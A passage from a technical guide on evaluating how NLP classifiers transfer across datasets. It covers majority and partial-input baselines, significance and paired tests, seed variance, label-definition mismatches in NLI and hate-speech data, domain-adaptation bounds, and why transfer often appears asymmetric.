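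For the same reason, AUROC can be high for a model that is unusable as it stands. In the fake-news test, it stayed high while F1 fell sharply. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that AUROC doesn't account for whether the predicted probabilities are accurate or whether one kind of error costs more than another. It also shows that AUROC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over a range of label frequencies. The model's scores determine that range, so AUROC averages over different label frequencies for different models.

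Average precision, another ranking measure, is less suitable for comparing datasets because it depends on how common the positive label is (a random ranking scores about the share of positives). *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* treats the fall in average precision from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as a real loss of ability because the measure needs no threshold, but part of that fall may come from positives being rarer in the new dataset.

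If a metric needs a threshold, the threshold should be chosen the same way for every model in the comparison. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) found an apparent F1 gain of 0.089 on a diabetes dataset, with a confidence interval well above zero. The gain disappeared once the baseline's threshold was also chosen on source data.

### How large must the gap be?

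Suppose a model scores 64% on a target where the majority baseline is 60%. If its true accuracy were 60%, the standard error (the typical chance variation in the score) would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) for n test examples. With 500 examples this is 2.2 points, so the four-point lead is 1.8 standard errors (z = 1.8). With 2,000 examples the standard error is 1.1 points and z is 3.7. By convention, researchers call a result significant when z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The lead is therefore strong evidence that the model beats the baseline if the test has 2,000 examples, but inconclusive if it has 500. About 580 examples would bring z to 1.96.

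#### Paired tests

When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the averages. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong give no evidence about which is better. If b is the number of questions that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does, the z-score for the difference is approximately (b − c)/√(b + c).

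Suppose two models score 64% and 60% on the same 500 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives z = 1.3 for the difference. A paired test gives z = 2.6 if the models differ in correctness on 60 questions, with the better model right on 40 of them and the other on 20. If they differ on 140, split 80 to 60, z is 1.7. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone, so a paper should publish the paired result or the individual predictions.

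A significance test for comparing two models can also compare a model with a constant answer. The imagined model on SICK beats "always neutral" on 3,396 pairs and loses to it on 3,357, which gives z = 0.5. The choice of metric matters more here than the choice of test, because a correct significance test on accuracy finds no evidence of skill in a model whose balanced accuracy is twice that of guessing.

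#### Test examples that belong together

All these formulas assume that the test examples are independent. SICK's pairs derive from 1,500 original ones, so a model that misreads one original sentence may get several pairs wrong. Miller gives formulas that allow for such clusters of related examples. Using them made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

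Clustering could affect the best result in the SICK table, where BERT trained on both datasets beat the majority baseline by 2.2 points. The naive standard error is 0.5 points, so z is about 4.5. If clustering tripled the standard error, z would fall to 1.5, and the only run that clearly beats the baseline would no longer do so.

The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for an underestimate of that size would lower the z of 3.7 in the 2,000-question example to between 1.5 and 2.2.

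#### Variation between seeds

These tests cover one trained model, and training with another seed can give a very different transfer score. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. In-domain accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

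Even in-domain, scores on small datasets can vary widely between random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds for RTE, a small entailment dataset, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If five runs with that spread averaged 64%, the standard error of the mean would be 1.9 points, and the lead over a 60% baseline would be 2.1 standard errors. That lead would not be significant at the 5% level, because with only five runs the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.78. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the same lead would be about 11 standard errors, well above the threshold.

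In an earlier experiment, a single run of a model trained on RTE with all nouns removed scored 47.3% on normal test pairs. In their 2026 study, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that this exactly matches the share of entailment pairs in the test data (131 of 277), which suggests that the model gave every pair the same answer. Their own three runs averaged 62.9%. Counting how often a model gives each label would quickly reveal this problem.

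More fine-tuning seeds don't remove the uncertainty from having few test questions, because every run answers the same ones. They also don't cover differences that arise in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each on the same new task. All of them did about equally well in pretraining, but their accuracy on kinds of examples missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less. These were tiny models trained on artificial data about the positions of cities, so the spread may be smaller in ordinary language models. Still, transfer results from five fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model may not hold for another with the same design.

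### Stronger baselines

Beating the majority baseline rules out always predicting the same label, but a model can beat it by using a shortcut. Stronger baselines show how much of the score a simpler explanation could account for.

#### Partial input

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each example, and that part should not be enough to determine the label. In NLI, the model usually sees the hypothesis without the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten NLI datasets in 2018. The models beat the majority baseline by a significant margin on several datasets.

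For a transfer experiment, the partial-input model should also be trained on the source dataset and tested on the target. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did something close to this in 2026. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on MultiNLI's hypotheses and tested it on both MultiNLI and new pairs written by language models. It scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on 168 new pairs in MultiNLI's style, and 41.9% on 148 new pairs written to avoid the best-known cues. So a full model trained on MultiNLI could score 65% on the new pairs in MultiNLI's style without showing any benefit from reading the premise. The same score on the other set would be much more impressive, because it would be 23 points above the word-counting classifier's.

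A high partial-input score may reflect facts that a large language model learned in pretraining rather than a shortcut. The same study used yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence with each question. A word-counting classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the majority baseline of 64.9%. But large language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUROC when the researchers withheld the evidence, most likely because they had learned the relevant biology in pretraining. Running the partial-input test with both a simple classifier and the full model is therefore worthwhile.

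#### Word counts

A word-counting classifier uses the whole input but ignores word order and has no pretraining. On ISOT, a collection of English real and fake news, Haroon's word-counting classifiers scored a perfect 1.000 in-domain, as did the fine-tuned language model. The language model's score is therefore not evidence that it learned anything beyond vocabulary. On another collection, WELFake, the language model's accuracy fell to 50.1%, below the 55.1% for always answering "fake". Haroon tested the word-counting classifiers only in-domain, so the results don't show whether they would have transferred any worse than the language model.

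*SoK* (2024) compared this baseline with methods that try to tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. On one widely used test set, a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 without using the language model, higher than the published methods. Its most useful words were mostly years, because the texts in the training data came from a different period than the texts outside it.

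#### The untuned model

The untuned model is often the hardest baseline to beat. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual model to detect euphemisms in English, raising its F1 on English from 0.71 to 0.85. On Turkish euphemisms, the fine-tuned model scored 0.68, while a baseline with frozen pretrained weights scored 0.72. Fine-tuning on English had made the model worse on Turkish, but a comparison with constant guessing alone could have made the result look like a partial success.

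The score to beat is high for current models. In the 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, three of the four untuned open models scored between 88.8% and 89.3% on MultiNLI, slightly above the 87.8% of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on it. The fourth, Muse Glimmer 30B, scored only 67.2%, but it gave the same label to 63% of the examples, and the paper's other figures imply a centred accuracy of about 82%. Fine-tuning could therefore raise this model's raw accuracy by about 15 points just by correcting its preference for one label.

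## What does a failed transfer show?

A model that scores 95% on its own dataset and barely beats always guessing the same label on another may have learned a shortcut, but at least five other explanations fit the same two scores. These explanations predict different mistakes, so a researcher can often tell them apart by looking at which examples the model gets wrong.

### Six explanations for a low score

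| Explanation | Expected errors | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Errors cluster where the shortcut and the task feature point to different labels | Compare target examples that have the same label, with and without the suspected cue |
| Different label definition | The model confuses two particular labels, and its answers are right by the source's definition | Relabel a sample of the target using the source's instructions |
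| Different label frequencies | Recall for each label stays at its in-domain level | Compare recalls, then refit the threshold |
| Unfamiliar text | Errors become more common as the text becomes less like the source | Compare accuracy on target examples that do and don't resemble the source |
| Noisy target labels | Errors look random, and a model trained on the target makes them too | Have several people relabel the same examples and measure how often they agree |
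| Too little training data | Scores vary between seeds and are still rising at the full training size | Plot the transfer score against the number of training examples |

A model can confuse the same two labels either because it relies on a shortcut or because it learned a different definition of them. Suppose a model trained on SNLI labels many of SICK's neutral pairs "contradiction". If it relies on negative words, it will make this mistake mostly on pairs that contain one, and it will also miss contradictions without them. If it has learned a looser definition of contradiction, negative words should make little difference.

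A change in label frequencies can push a model below the majority baseline even if it recognizes each label as well as before. A model with 85% recall on both of two labels has 85% accuracy whatever the mix. If the labels are equally common in the source, that is 35 points above the baseline. If only 10% of target examples are positive, always answering "no" scores 90%, five points better than the model. The model's 50% threshold is also wrong for the target. When it predicts a 50% probability of "yes", the probability in the target is only 10%, so "yes" is the better answer only when the predicted probability exceeds 90%. This assumes that the examples of each label look the same in both datasets. If recall falls for every label, something besides the label frequencies has changed.

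Random label noise has a more limited effect. In a two-class task where one in ten of the target's labels is wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Noise on that scale can't make a good model look like one that always predicts the same label.

The training-data check has to use the transfer score because the in-domain score can level off earlier. Even if the transfer score stops rising as training examples are added, more varied examples may still improve it when more of the same kind would not.

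### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new dataset. For a task with two labels, and any classifier *h* from a set *H* that the training method could choose from:

target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + distance + λ

The source error is the share of source examples that *h* gets wrong. The distance is the largest difference between the datasets in how often two classifiers from *H* disagree. It depends only on the inputs, so a researcher can estimate it without target labels. The finite-sample version adds a term for error in this estimate. Lambda is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in *H* could achieve.

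In the toy case with datasets A and B, the model trained on A follows the shortcut and has a source error of 5%. The shortcut contributes to the distance because it disagrees with the task feature on 18.5% of examples in A and 50% in B, which makes the distance 31.5 points. The best single classifier follows the task feature and gets 15% wrong in each dataset, so λ is 30%. The bound on the target error is therefore 5 + 31.5 + 30 = 66.5%, and the actual error is 50%.

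Lambda is also a lower limit on the sum of a classifier's source and target errors. If λ is 30% and a model gets only 5% of the source wrong, it must get at least 25% of the target wrong. So when two datasets give opposite labels to the same kinds of input, a model that does well on one must do badly on the other, and a better training method won't help it transfer.

But a high λ doesn't prove that the labels disagree. In the toy case the labels mean the same thing in both datasets, and λ is 30% only because the task feature is imperfect. Noisy labels would raise it too. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that λ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose, and gives another bound that replaces λ with the distance between the two datasets' labelling rules. Ben-David and colleagues also give a bound with such a term, which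 they expect to be small in practice. That is reasonable for spam, their opening example, but not for contradiction or hate speech.

A low λ doesn't prove that the datasets agree either, because a model that recognises which dataset a text comes from can apply a different definition to each. In that case the bound is high because the distance is large. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell source examples from target ones. If its error rate is *e*, the distance is about 1 − 2*e*. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gives a distance of about 0.9, and the bound then allows almost any target error. For large models the bound is therefore more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a number to calculate. Even a high bound doesn't imply that a transfer will fail. For the model trained on B in the toy case, the bound is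 76.5% but the actual error on A is 15%.

### Label mismatch between SNLI and SICK

Many NLI pairs, like the one about dogs and a couch, are contradictions only if both sentences describe the same event. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) dealt with this in SNLI by telling workers that both sentences were captions for the same photo, which favours "contradiction". SICK's annotators saw a short example of each label but didn't know where the sentences came from.

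Bowman and colleagues trained a small neural network on SNLI, without a pretrained language model. It scored 46.7% on SICK's test set, below the majority baseline, and labelled more neutral pairs "contradiction" than "neutral". They suggested that subtle differences in how the labelling task was presented to the annotators might explain this.

Later relabelling of SICK supports this suspicion. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) checked all 9,927 pairs, assuming that both sentences describe the same event wherever that is plausible. They accepted the original label where several logic-based programs agreed with it, and labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand. Under a strictly logical reading, their tables show 1,064 changes from one label to another, or about 11% of the dataset (the text says around 9%). Of these, 699 were from neutral to contradiction.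 In one such pair, the first sentence has four people walking on a beach and the second has them sitting on it.

These changes can explain only part of the failed transfer. If BERT trained on SNLI gave the new label to every changed pair, its accuracy on SICK would rise from 56.9% to at most about 68%, still far below the 84.6% of the best system in the original competition. The mismatch in label definitions could have a larger effect than this, because SNLI's definition of contradiction seems looser than the relabelling rule's. For example, all five annotators of the SNLI pair "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" labelled it a contradiction. Under the relabelling rule it would probably be neutral, since nothing connects the man to the car. Measuring the effect directly would require people to relabel SICK under SNLI's own instructions.

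Some of the changes may also be noise. An earlier project checked 3,016 SICK pairs and changed 409 labels, 190 of them from neutral to contradiction. *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed those 409 pairs and agreed with the new label for only 246. The two groups of specialists disagreed on 40% of these pairs, so one group's corrections aren't a reliable measure of how far two definitions differ.

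Kalouli and colleagues also tested whether the new labels improve transfer in the other direction, from SICK to the larger datasets. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI was 52.2% after training on the original labels, 52.3% with the strictly logical ones and 53.0% with a second set based on common sense. The gain was larger on MultiNLI's questions from familiar genres, where accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.7% with the logical labels and 57.3% with the common-sense ones. BERT did slightly worse with the new labels on both datasets. If the definition of contradiction were the main obstacle, the improvement on SNLI should have been much bigger. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that one reason it wasn't is unfamiliar text, because SNLI has many fragments without a verb, such as "boy in field", and SICK has none. SICK's 4,500 training pairs may also be too few.

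### Abusive language

Researchers have studied failed transfer extensively in the detection of hate speech and online abuse. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed this work and found that fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1 when tested on another dataset. Some older models lost more than 30. The review also compares the instructions that annotators received for four collections of tweets, each known by the name of its first author:

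| Dataset | Possible targets of hate speech | Borderline posts |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem | A minority | Using a racial or sexist slur is enough |
| Davidson | Any group or its members | An offensive word is not enough by itself |
| Founta | A person or group, because of attributes such as race, religion or disability | No further guidance |
| Basile | Women or immigrants | Leaves out hate against anyone else and merely offensive language |

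A model that had learned Davidson's definition perfectly would flag a hateful tweet about disabled people, and this would be an error under Basile's labels.

The same datasets also contain shortcuts. Hate speech is rare, so researchers search for it with keywords or collect posts from people known to write it. Yin and Zubiaga report that two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in the Waseem dataset, and that their tweets appear in both the training and test sets. A model can therefore score well by recognising how these two people write. "Football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate in that dataset, because many of the sexist tweets were about women in sports.

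#### From Wikipedia comments to tweets

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tried to separate several of these causes. They fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled as toxic or normal. "Toxic" meant rude, hateful or aggressive enough to make someone likely to leave the conversation. They then tested the model on tweets from Founta and Waseem. Its macro-F1 was 0.90, which looks like a successful transfer, but the share of tweets it classified correctly varied enormously between classes:

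| Class of tweet | All tweets | Tweets on Wikipedia-like topics | All tweets, after removing normal comments on those topics from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 43% | 67% |
| Racist | 35% | 20% | 40% |
| Sexist | 26% | 17% | 30% |
| Normal | 96% | 99% | 97% |

The overall score hid the failures because the test set had 27,150 abusive tweets and only 5,406 racist or sexist ones. The order of the classes is consistent with a difference in definitions. Founta's "abusive" label means roughly the same as Wikipedia's "toxic", while a sexist tweet can be polite.

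The breakdown by topic also suggests a shortcut. A topic model grouped the texts by vocabulary, and one group consisted mostly of swearing. In this group, the classifier caught at least 99% of the offensive tweets in each class but correctly classified only 26% of the normal tweets, so it seems to have treated swearing itself as toxic. The 26% figure is based on only about 50 tweets.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then varied the size and class balance of the training data. Increasing it from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and normal ones, did not change average accuracy, so a shortage of such data was not the problem. Adding more normal comments made the model better on normal tweets and worse on every offensive class. Macro-F1 hardly reflected this trade-off. It was 0.896 with equal numbers and 0.899 with the full dataset, where normal comments outnumber toxic ones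 by about ten to one.

Removing normal comments about topics such as editing and citing sources improved the results for all five classes. A change in the balance of labels could not have done this. Before the removal, the model could partly identify normal comments by their Wikipedia vocabulary, which tweets mostly lack. But the gains were at most five points, and the model still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Unfamiliar topics therefore explain only a small part of the failure, and the different definitions probably explain much of the rest.

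#### Different targets, same datasets

Performance can also drop sharply when label definitions don't differ. For *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built a separate collection of hate speech for each targeted group, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Every collection drew equally on the same four datasets and contained 30% hate speech, so differences in annotation or label frequency between datasets can't easily explain the results. A model's F1 on hate speech was often above 70 for the group in its training data and below 40 for another group. Models transferred better between groups in the same category, such as two religions.

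Hate against different groups uses different slurs and stereotypes, so some of this drop comes from unfamiliar text. Some may come from a shortcut, if the models learned to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but a further test could, by counting how many harmless posts each model flags when they mention the group it was trained on.

#### Larger models

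Larger models reduce the problem but haven't removed it. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) fine-tuned models of several sizes on one dataset of indirectly expressed hate, tested them on others, and found that transfer improved with model size. *PersonaHate* (2026), which trains detectors on synthetic posts, still describes poor transfer as a common failure. Its best models reached an F1 above 70% on three of four other datasets, although those datasets label hate in different ways.

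In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reading a post from applying a definition of hate. A language model answers ten yes/no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile. A small decision tree trained on the source dataset then uses the answers to label the post. Ordinary fine-tuning usually did better in-domain, but the checklist's performance dropped less when the dataset changed, and with several training sets it matched or beat fine-tuning on the new data. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a tree given only the ten answers can't learn how two prolific users write. It can still learn the source's definition of hate, which may be why the checklist did not always do better.

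Researchers often merge labels when datasets define them differently. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) combines sixteen datasets this way, counting "offensive" and "abusive" posts as hate, and warns readers to keep the merging in mind when comparing results across datasets. As a result of the merging, a rude tweet with no target counts as hate speech in one dataset and as normal in another.

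### Three repairs that help to identify the cause

#### Relabelling a sample

The most direct test of a label mismatch is to have people relabel a few hundred target examples under the source's instructions, without seeing the existing labels or the model's answers. If their labels mostly match the model's answers where it disagrees with the dataset, the model has learned the source's definition correctly and the low score reflects a mismatch. If their labels match the dataset's instead, the model is wrong by either definition. If the people often disagree with each other, the labels are noisy or the examples are ambiguous.

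The sample should include examples the model got right according to the original labels, because relabelling only its errors can raise the score but never lower it. Each example also needs several annotators, given how often the two groups of specialists disagreed about SICK.

#### Refitting only the threshold

A small labelled sample from the target is enough to choose a new threshold while leaving the model unchanged. (With three or more labels, the equivalent is to add a constant to each label's score.) The researcher should then measure accuracy on other target examples. If the accuracy is close to that of a model trained on the target, the transferred model was already ranking examples well, and the original threshold was the problem.

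That result suggests different label frequencies, but it could also mean that the datasets differ in how severe speech must be to count. If one dataset counts any rudeness as abuse and the other only severe attacks, a model trained on the first may only need a stricter threshold. A new threshold can't fix a difference in the type of speech covered. For example, no threshold on a general hate-speech score will pick out only hate against women and immigrants, as Basile's labels require. A new threshold also won't help much if the model ranks examples using a shortcut that fails in the target dataset.

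#### Training on a few target examples

Researchers can also fine-tune the transferred model on a small number of target examples and compare it with a fresh pretrained model fine-tuned on the same examples. If the transferred model does better, it learned something useful for the target from the source. If the two do equally well, there is no sign that it did. If the transferred model does worse, training on the source made the target harder to learn.

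Bowman and colleagues did this with all of SICK's training data. The network that had scored 46.7% on SICK after training on SNLI alone reached 80.8% after further training on SICK, compared with 71.3% for a network trained only on SICK. It had learned a good deal from SNLI that helped on SICK, even though its transfer score was worse than always answering "neutral".

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, designed the same comparison with 50, 200 and 500 target examples. They argue that if the transferred model is clearly ahead with few examples, the original gap came mainly from different annotation standards. But different label frequencies would produce the same lead, and about two-thirds of the posts in their source dataset are inoffensive, compared with 11.8% of the English posts in the target. A lead could also come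 from the answer format or the style of the posts, so the shuffled-label control should get the same few examples. Only a lead over that control shows that the transferred model learned something useful from the source's labels.

Researchers should also retest the adapted model on the source test set. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few target examples without source data reduced performance on the source task four to nine times as much as training on both datasets together. Most of that loss therefore comes from training on the target alone, not from incompatible labels. If a jointly trained model still loses accuracy on one dataset as it gains accuracy on the other, conflicting labels become a more likely explanation, though a model too small to learn both datasets would show the same pattern.

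## Why does transfer often work better in one direction than the other?

Transfer from dataset A to dataset B can appear to fail while transfer from B to A appears to work. This asymmetry often comes from comparing the transfer scores with the wrong reference score, and it can disappear once the comparison is fair. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that B is better training data or that A contains a shortcut, although sometimes one of these is true.

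### How well a dataset teaches and how easy it is

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, built an early transfer matrix in computer vision. They took six collections of photographs, trained a classifier on each to pick out the images that contain a car, and tested every classifier on all six. They interpreted each row of the matrix as showing how well a classifier trained on one dataset does on the others, and each column as showing how easy one dataset is for classifiers trained on the others.

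The classifier trained on Caltech101 had an average precision of 96.9 on Caltech101's own test images but averaged only 26.7 on the other five datasets. The average precision of the one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. Torralba and Efros concluded from their experiments that Caltech101 was extremely biased and that researchers should have retired it long before.

These figures make the two datasets look more different than they are. Only PASCAL's average, 32.6, includes a score on Caltech101's easy images. On the four datasets that were new to both classifiers, PASCAL averages 29.7 and Caltech101 28.5. The two were about equally good as training data for this task, and Caltech101's large drop is mostly due to how easy its own test is.

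The same is true of direct transfer between the two. Training on Caltech101 and testing on PASCAL gave 19.5, more than half of the 35.2 that a classifier trained on PASCAL itself got. The reverse gave a higher score, 44.2, but this was less than half of the 96.9 from training and testing on Caltech101.

A second task, in which the model had to find the car within the image, gives stronger evidence for Caltech101's bad reputation. On the same four datasets, detectors trained on PASCAL averaged about 61, while those trained on Caltech101 averaged about 25.

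### Two ways to measure a drop

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI appears strongly asymmetric. BERT trained on SNLI lost 14.9 points of accuracy when tested on MultiNLI instead of SNLI (from 90.4% to 75.5%), but BERT trained on MultiNLI lost only 3.6 points when tested on SNLI (from 84.0% to 80.4%). They suggested that SNLI's simpler sentences might be the reason.

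Their results support this. As with RoBERTa earlier, comparing the models on the same test removes most of the difference between the two directions. The SNLI model trails the MultiNLI model by 8.5 points on MultiNLI and leads it by 10.0 on SNLI, so by this measure transfer to SNLI was slightly worse.

To compare the two directions on one scale, a researcher can calculate the share of the achievable improvement that the transferred model achieves:

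recovered fraction = (transfer score − baseline) / (score of a model trained on the target − baseline)

SNLI and MultiNLI each have three labels of nearly equal frequency, so the baseline is about 33.3%. For BERT, the recovered fraction is (75.5 − 33.3) / (84.0 − 33.3) = 83% from SNLI to MultiNLI and (80.4 − 33.3) / (90.4 − 33.3) = 82% from MultiNLI to SNLI. The table repeats the calculation for two of the older models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the accuracies and the drops from the in-domain score. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies.

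| Model | Direction | Transfer score | Drop from in-domain score | Gap to a model trained on the target | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI to MultiNLI | 75.5% | 14.9 | 8.5 | 83% |
| BERT | MultiNLI to SNLI | 80.4% | 3.6 | 10.0 | 82% |
| BiLSTM-max | SNLI to MultiNLI | 55.7% | 30.4 | 17.4 | 56% |
| BiLSTM-max | MultiNLI to SNLI | 63.8% | 9.3 | 22.3 | 58% |
| ESIM | SNLI to MultiNLI | 59.2% | 28.8 | 17.6 | 60% |
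| ESIM | MultiNLI to SNLI | 66.4% | 10.4 | 21.6 | 61% |

The drop is about three or four times larger in one direction than in the other, but the recovered fractions are almost identical. For the other three models, the two fractions also differ by less than three points. The recovered fraction varies far more between models than between directions.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, explain where the false asymmetry comes from. They call the fall from the source's in-domain score the source drop, and the gap to a model trained on the target the target drop. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

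source drop = target drop + (in-domain score on the source − in-domain score on the target)

For BERT, the in-domain scores differ by 6.4 points. The source drop is 8.5 + 6.4 = 14.9 points from SNLI to MultiNLI and 10.0 − 6.4 = 3.6 points from MultiNLI to SNLI. Comparing these drops counts the difference in difficulty twice, because it makes one drop look larger and the other smaller.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 combinations of model, source and target across seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models on NLI, where the datasets were five genres of MultiNLI, the difference between in-domain scores accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% in the target drop. A large source drop on NLI therefore mostly meant that the model had moved to a harder genre.

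That doesn't hold for every task. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model has to find the features a review discusses and judge the opinion of each, fine-tuned models lost about 23 points on average when they changed dataset. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 27% of the variation in the source drop. Correcting for difficulty makes less difference when transfer really does go badly.

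### What can go wrong with the recovered fraction

In the recovered fraction, every point of accuracy counts equally. BERT's results look different when errors are compared instead. On MultiNLI, the transferred model made about 1.5 times as many errors as the model trained on that dataset (24.5% against 16.0%). On SNLI, the transferred model made about twice as many as the one trained on SNLI (19.6% against 9.6%). Neither scale is the correct one, so an asymmetry that appears on only one of them is weak evidence of a difference between the datasets.

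Part of the score of the model trained on the target may also come from a shortcut. In the toy case with datasets A and B, the model that follows the task feature recovers only 78% of the achievable gain on A, because the model trained on A gets the rest from its shortcut. A recovered fraction below 100% therefore doesn't always mean the transferred model failed to learn part of the task.

Random variation can also make transfer look better in one direction. In the RoBERTa experiments described earlier, transfer scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.9 points, or 1 to 2 points of recovered fraction when the achievable gain is about 55 points. With only one run per direction, a difference between the fractions is worth explaining only if it is at least about four points. When the achievable gain is only a few points, the fraction is too unstable to be worth calculating.

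Finally, the fraction doesn't correct for differences in training set size. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on 550,152 pairs from SNLI and 392,702 from MultiNLI. Equal sizes might have changed the two fractions, though probably not by much with datasets this large.

### Label imbalance and answer length

Some asymmetries remain after these corrections. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which are untested. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tested one explanation, label imbalance, by changing the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on nine datasets, using 10,000 examples from each, and tested the models on a range of tasks.

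Two of the datasets, Flipkart (products from an Indian shopping site) and IMDB (films), contain reviews with sentiment labels. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 63.6% on Flipkart and 51.5% on IMDB. Measured from these baselines, training on IMDB recovered 76% of the achievable gain on Flipkart, and training on Flipkart recovered 64% of the achievable gain on IMDB.

Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative Flipkart reviews from about 20% to 50% and trained again. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, which cut the recovered fraction from 64% to 16%. This change to the label balance of one source dataset turned a mild asymmetry into a severe one.

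Transfer from Flipkart to IMDB got worse after Flipkart was rebalanced. This is surprising because IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so rebalancing made the two datasets' labels more alike. The paper suggests that natural imbalance can preserve useful expectations for targets with a similar imbalance, but this doesn't explain the result for IMDB, which is balanced.

Its other suggestion is more plausible. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, so a model trained on more negative reviews may have learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review. IMDB's reviews have similar lengths whatever their label, and the rebalanced model did label too many of them negative. Testing this explanation would have required matching the lengths of positive and negative reviews as well as their numbers. The experiment shows that label balance can change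 transfer a great deal, but it doesn't establish why.

Rebalancing also appeared to help on a dataset of toxic text, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.1%. But the paper's main results list the original Flipkart model's accuracy on the same dataset as 49.1%. If that figure is correct, the gain was only one percentage point.

The study also found that transfer between code and maths was asymmetric. Training on code raised accuracy on school maths problems by 9.4 points, from 9.8% to 19.2%. Training on maths lowered accuracy on code by about one point, which is within the range of chance for a test of 2,000 questions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that code helped because the code dataset and the school maths problems both call for fairly long answers. Training on a different maths dataset, with much shorter answers, raised accuracy on the school problems by only 3.6 points. But they did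 not test this explanation by varying answer length while keeping everything else fixed. Code and maths are also different tasks, so this result is weaker evidence about shortcuts than a comparison of two datasets for the same task would be.

### A shortcut in only one dataset

If dataset A contains a shortcut and dataset B doesn't, transfer from A to B should be worse than transfer from B to A. Two counting datasets are an unusually well-matched candidate for this asymmetry. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model has left to write in its answer. In one dataset the model counts up from 0 to a given number, and in the other it counts down from that number to 0. Both have 301 training examples, similar prompts and the same definition of the quantity to predict.

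For a numerical prediction like this one, the equivalent of the majority baseline is guessing the target dataset's median every time. On Llama-3.1-8B, that guess is off by 118 tokens on average for both datasets. A probe trained on counting up was off by 99 tokens on counting down, but one trained on counting down was off by 184 tokens on counting up, much worse than the constant guess.

Transfer is probably asymmetric because, in a countdown, the current number alone shows how much is left. When the model has just written "40", it has 40 numbers left. A probe can do very well by reading only that number, and the countdown probe's error on its own dataset was only 4 tokens. The same rule fails when the model counts up, because a larger number then means that less remains. If each number takes two tokens, a probe that followed the countdown rule exactly would be wrong by about 200 tokens on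 average on the counting-up data, close to the measured 184. A probe trained on counting up has no such rule to learn, because the amount left depends on both the current number and the final one.

This account is an inference from the scores, because Merzouk and colleagues did not check what information the countdown probe used. Even in the better direction, transfer was weak. The probe trained on counting up beat the constant guess on counting down in two of the three language models, and only modestly. The probe trained on counting down failed on counting up in all three.

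### Broader source data

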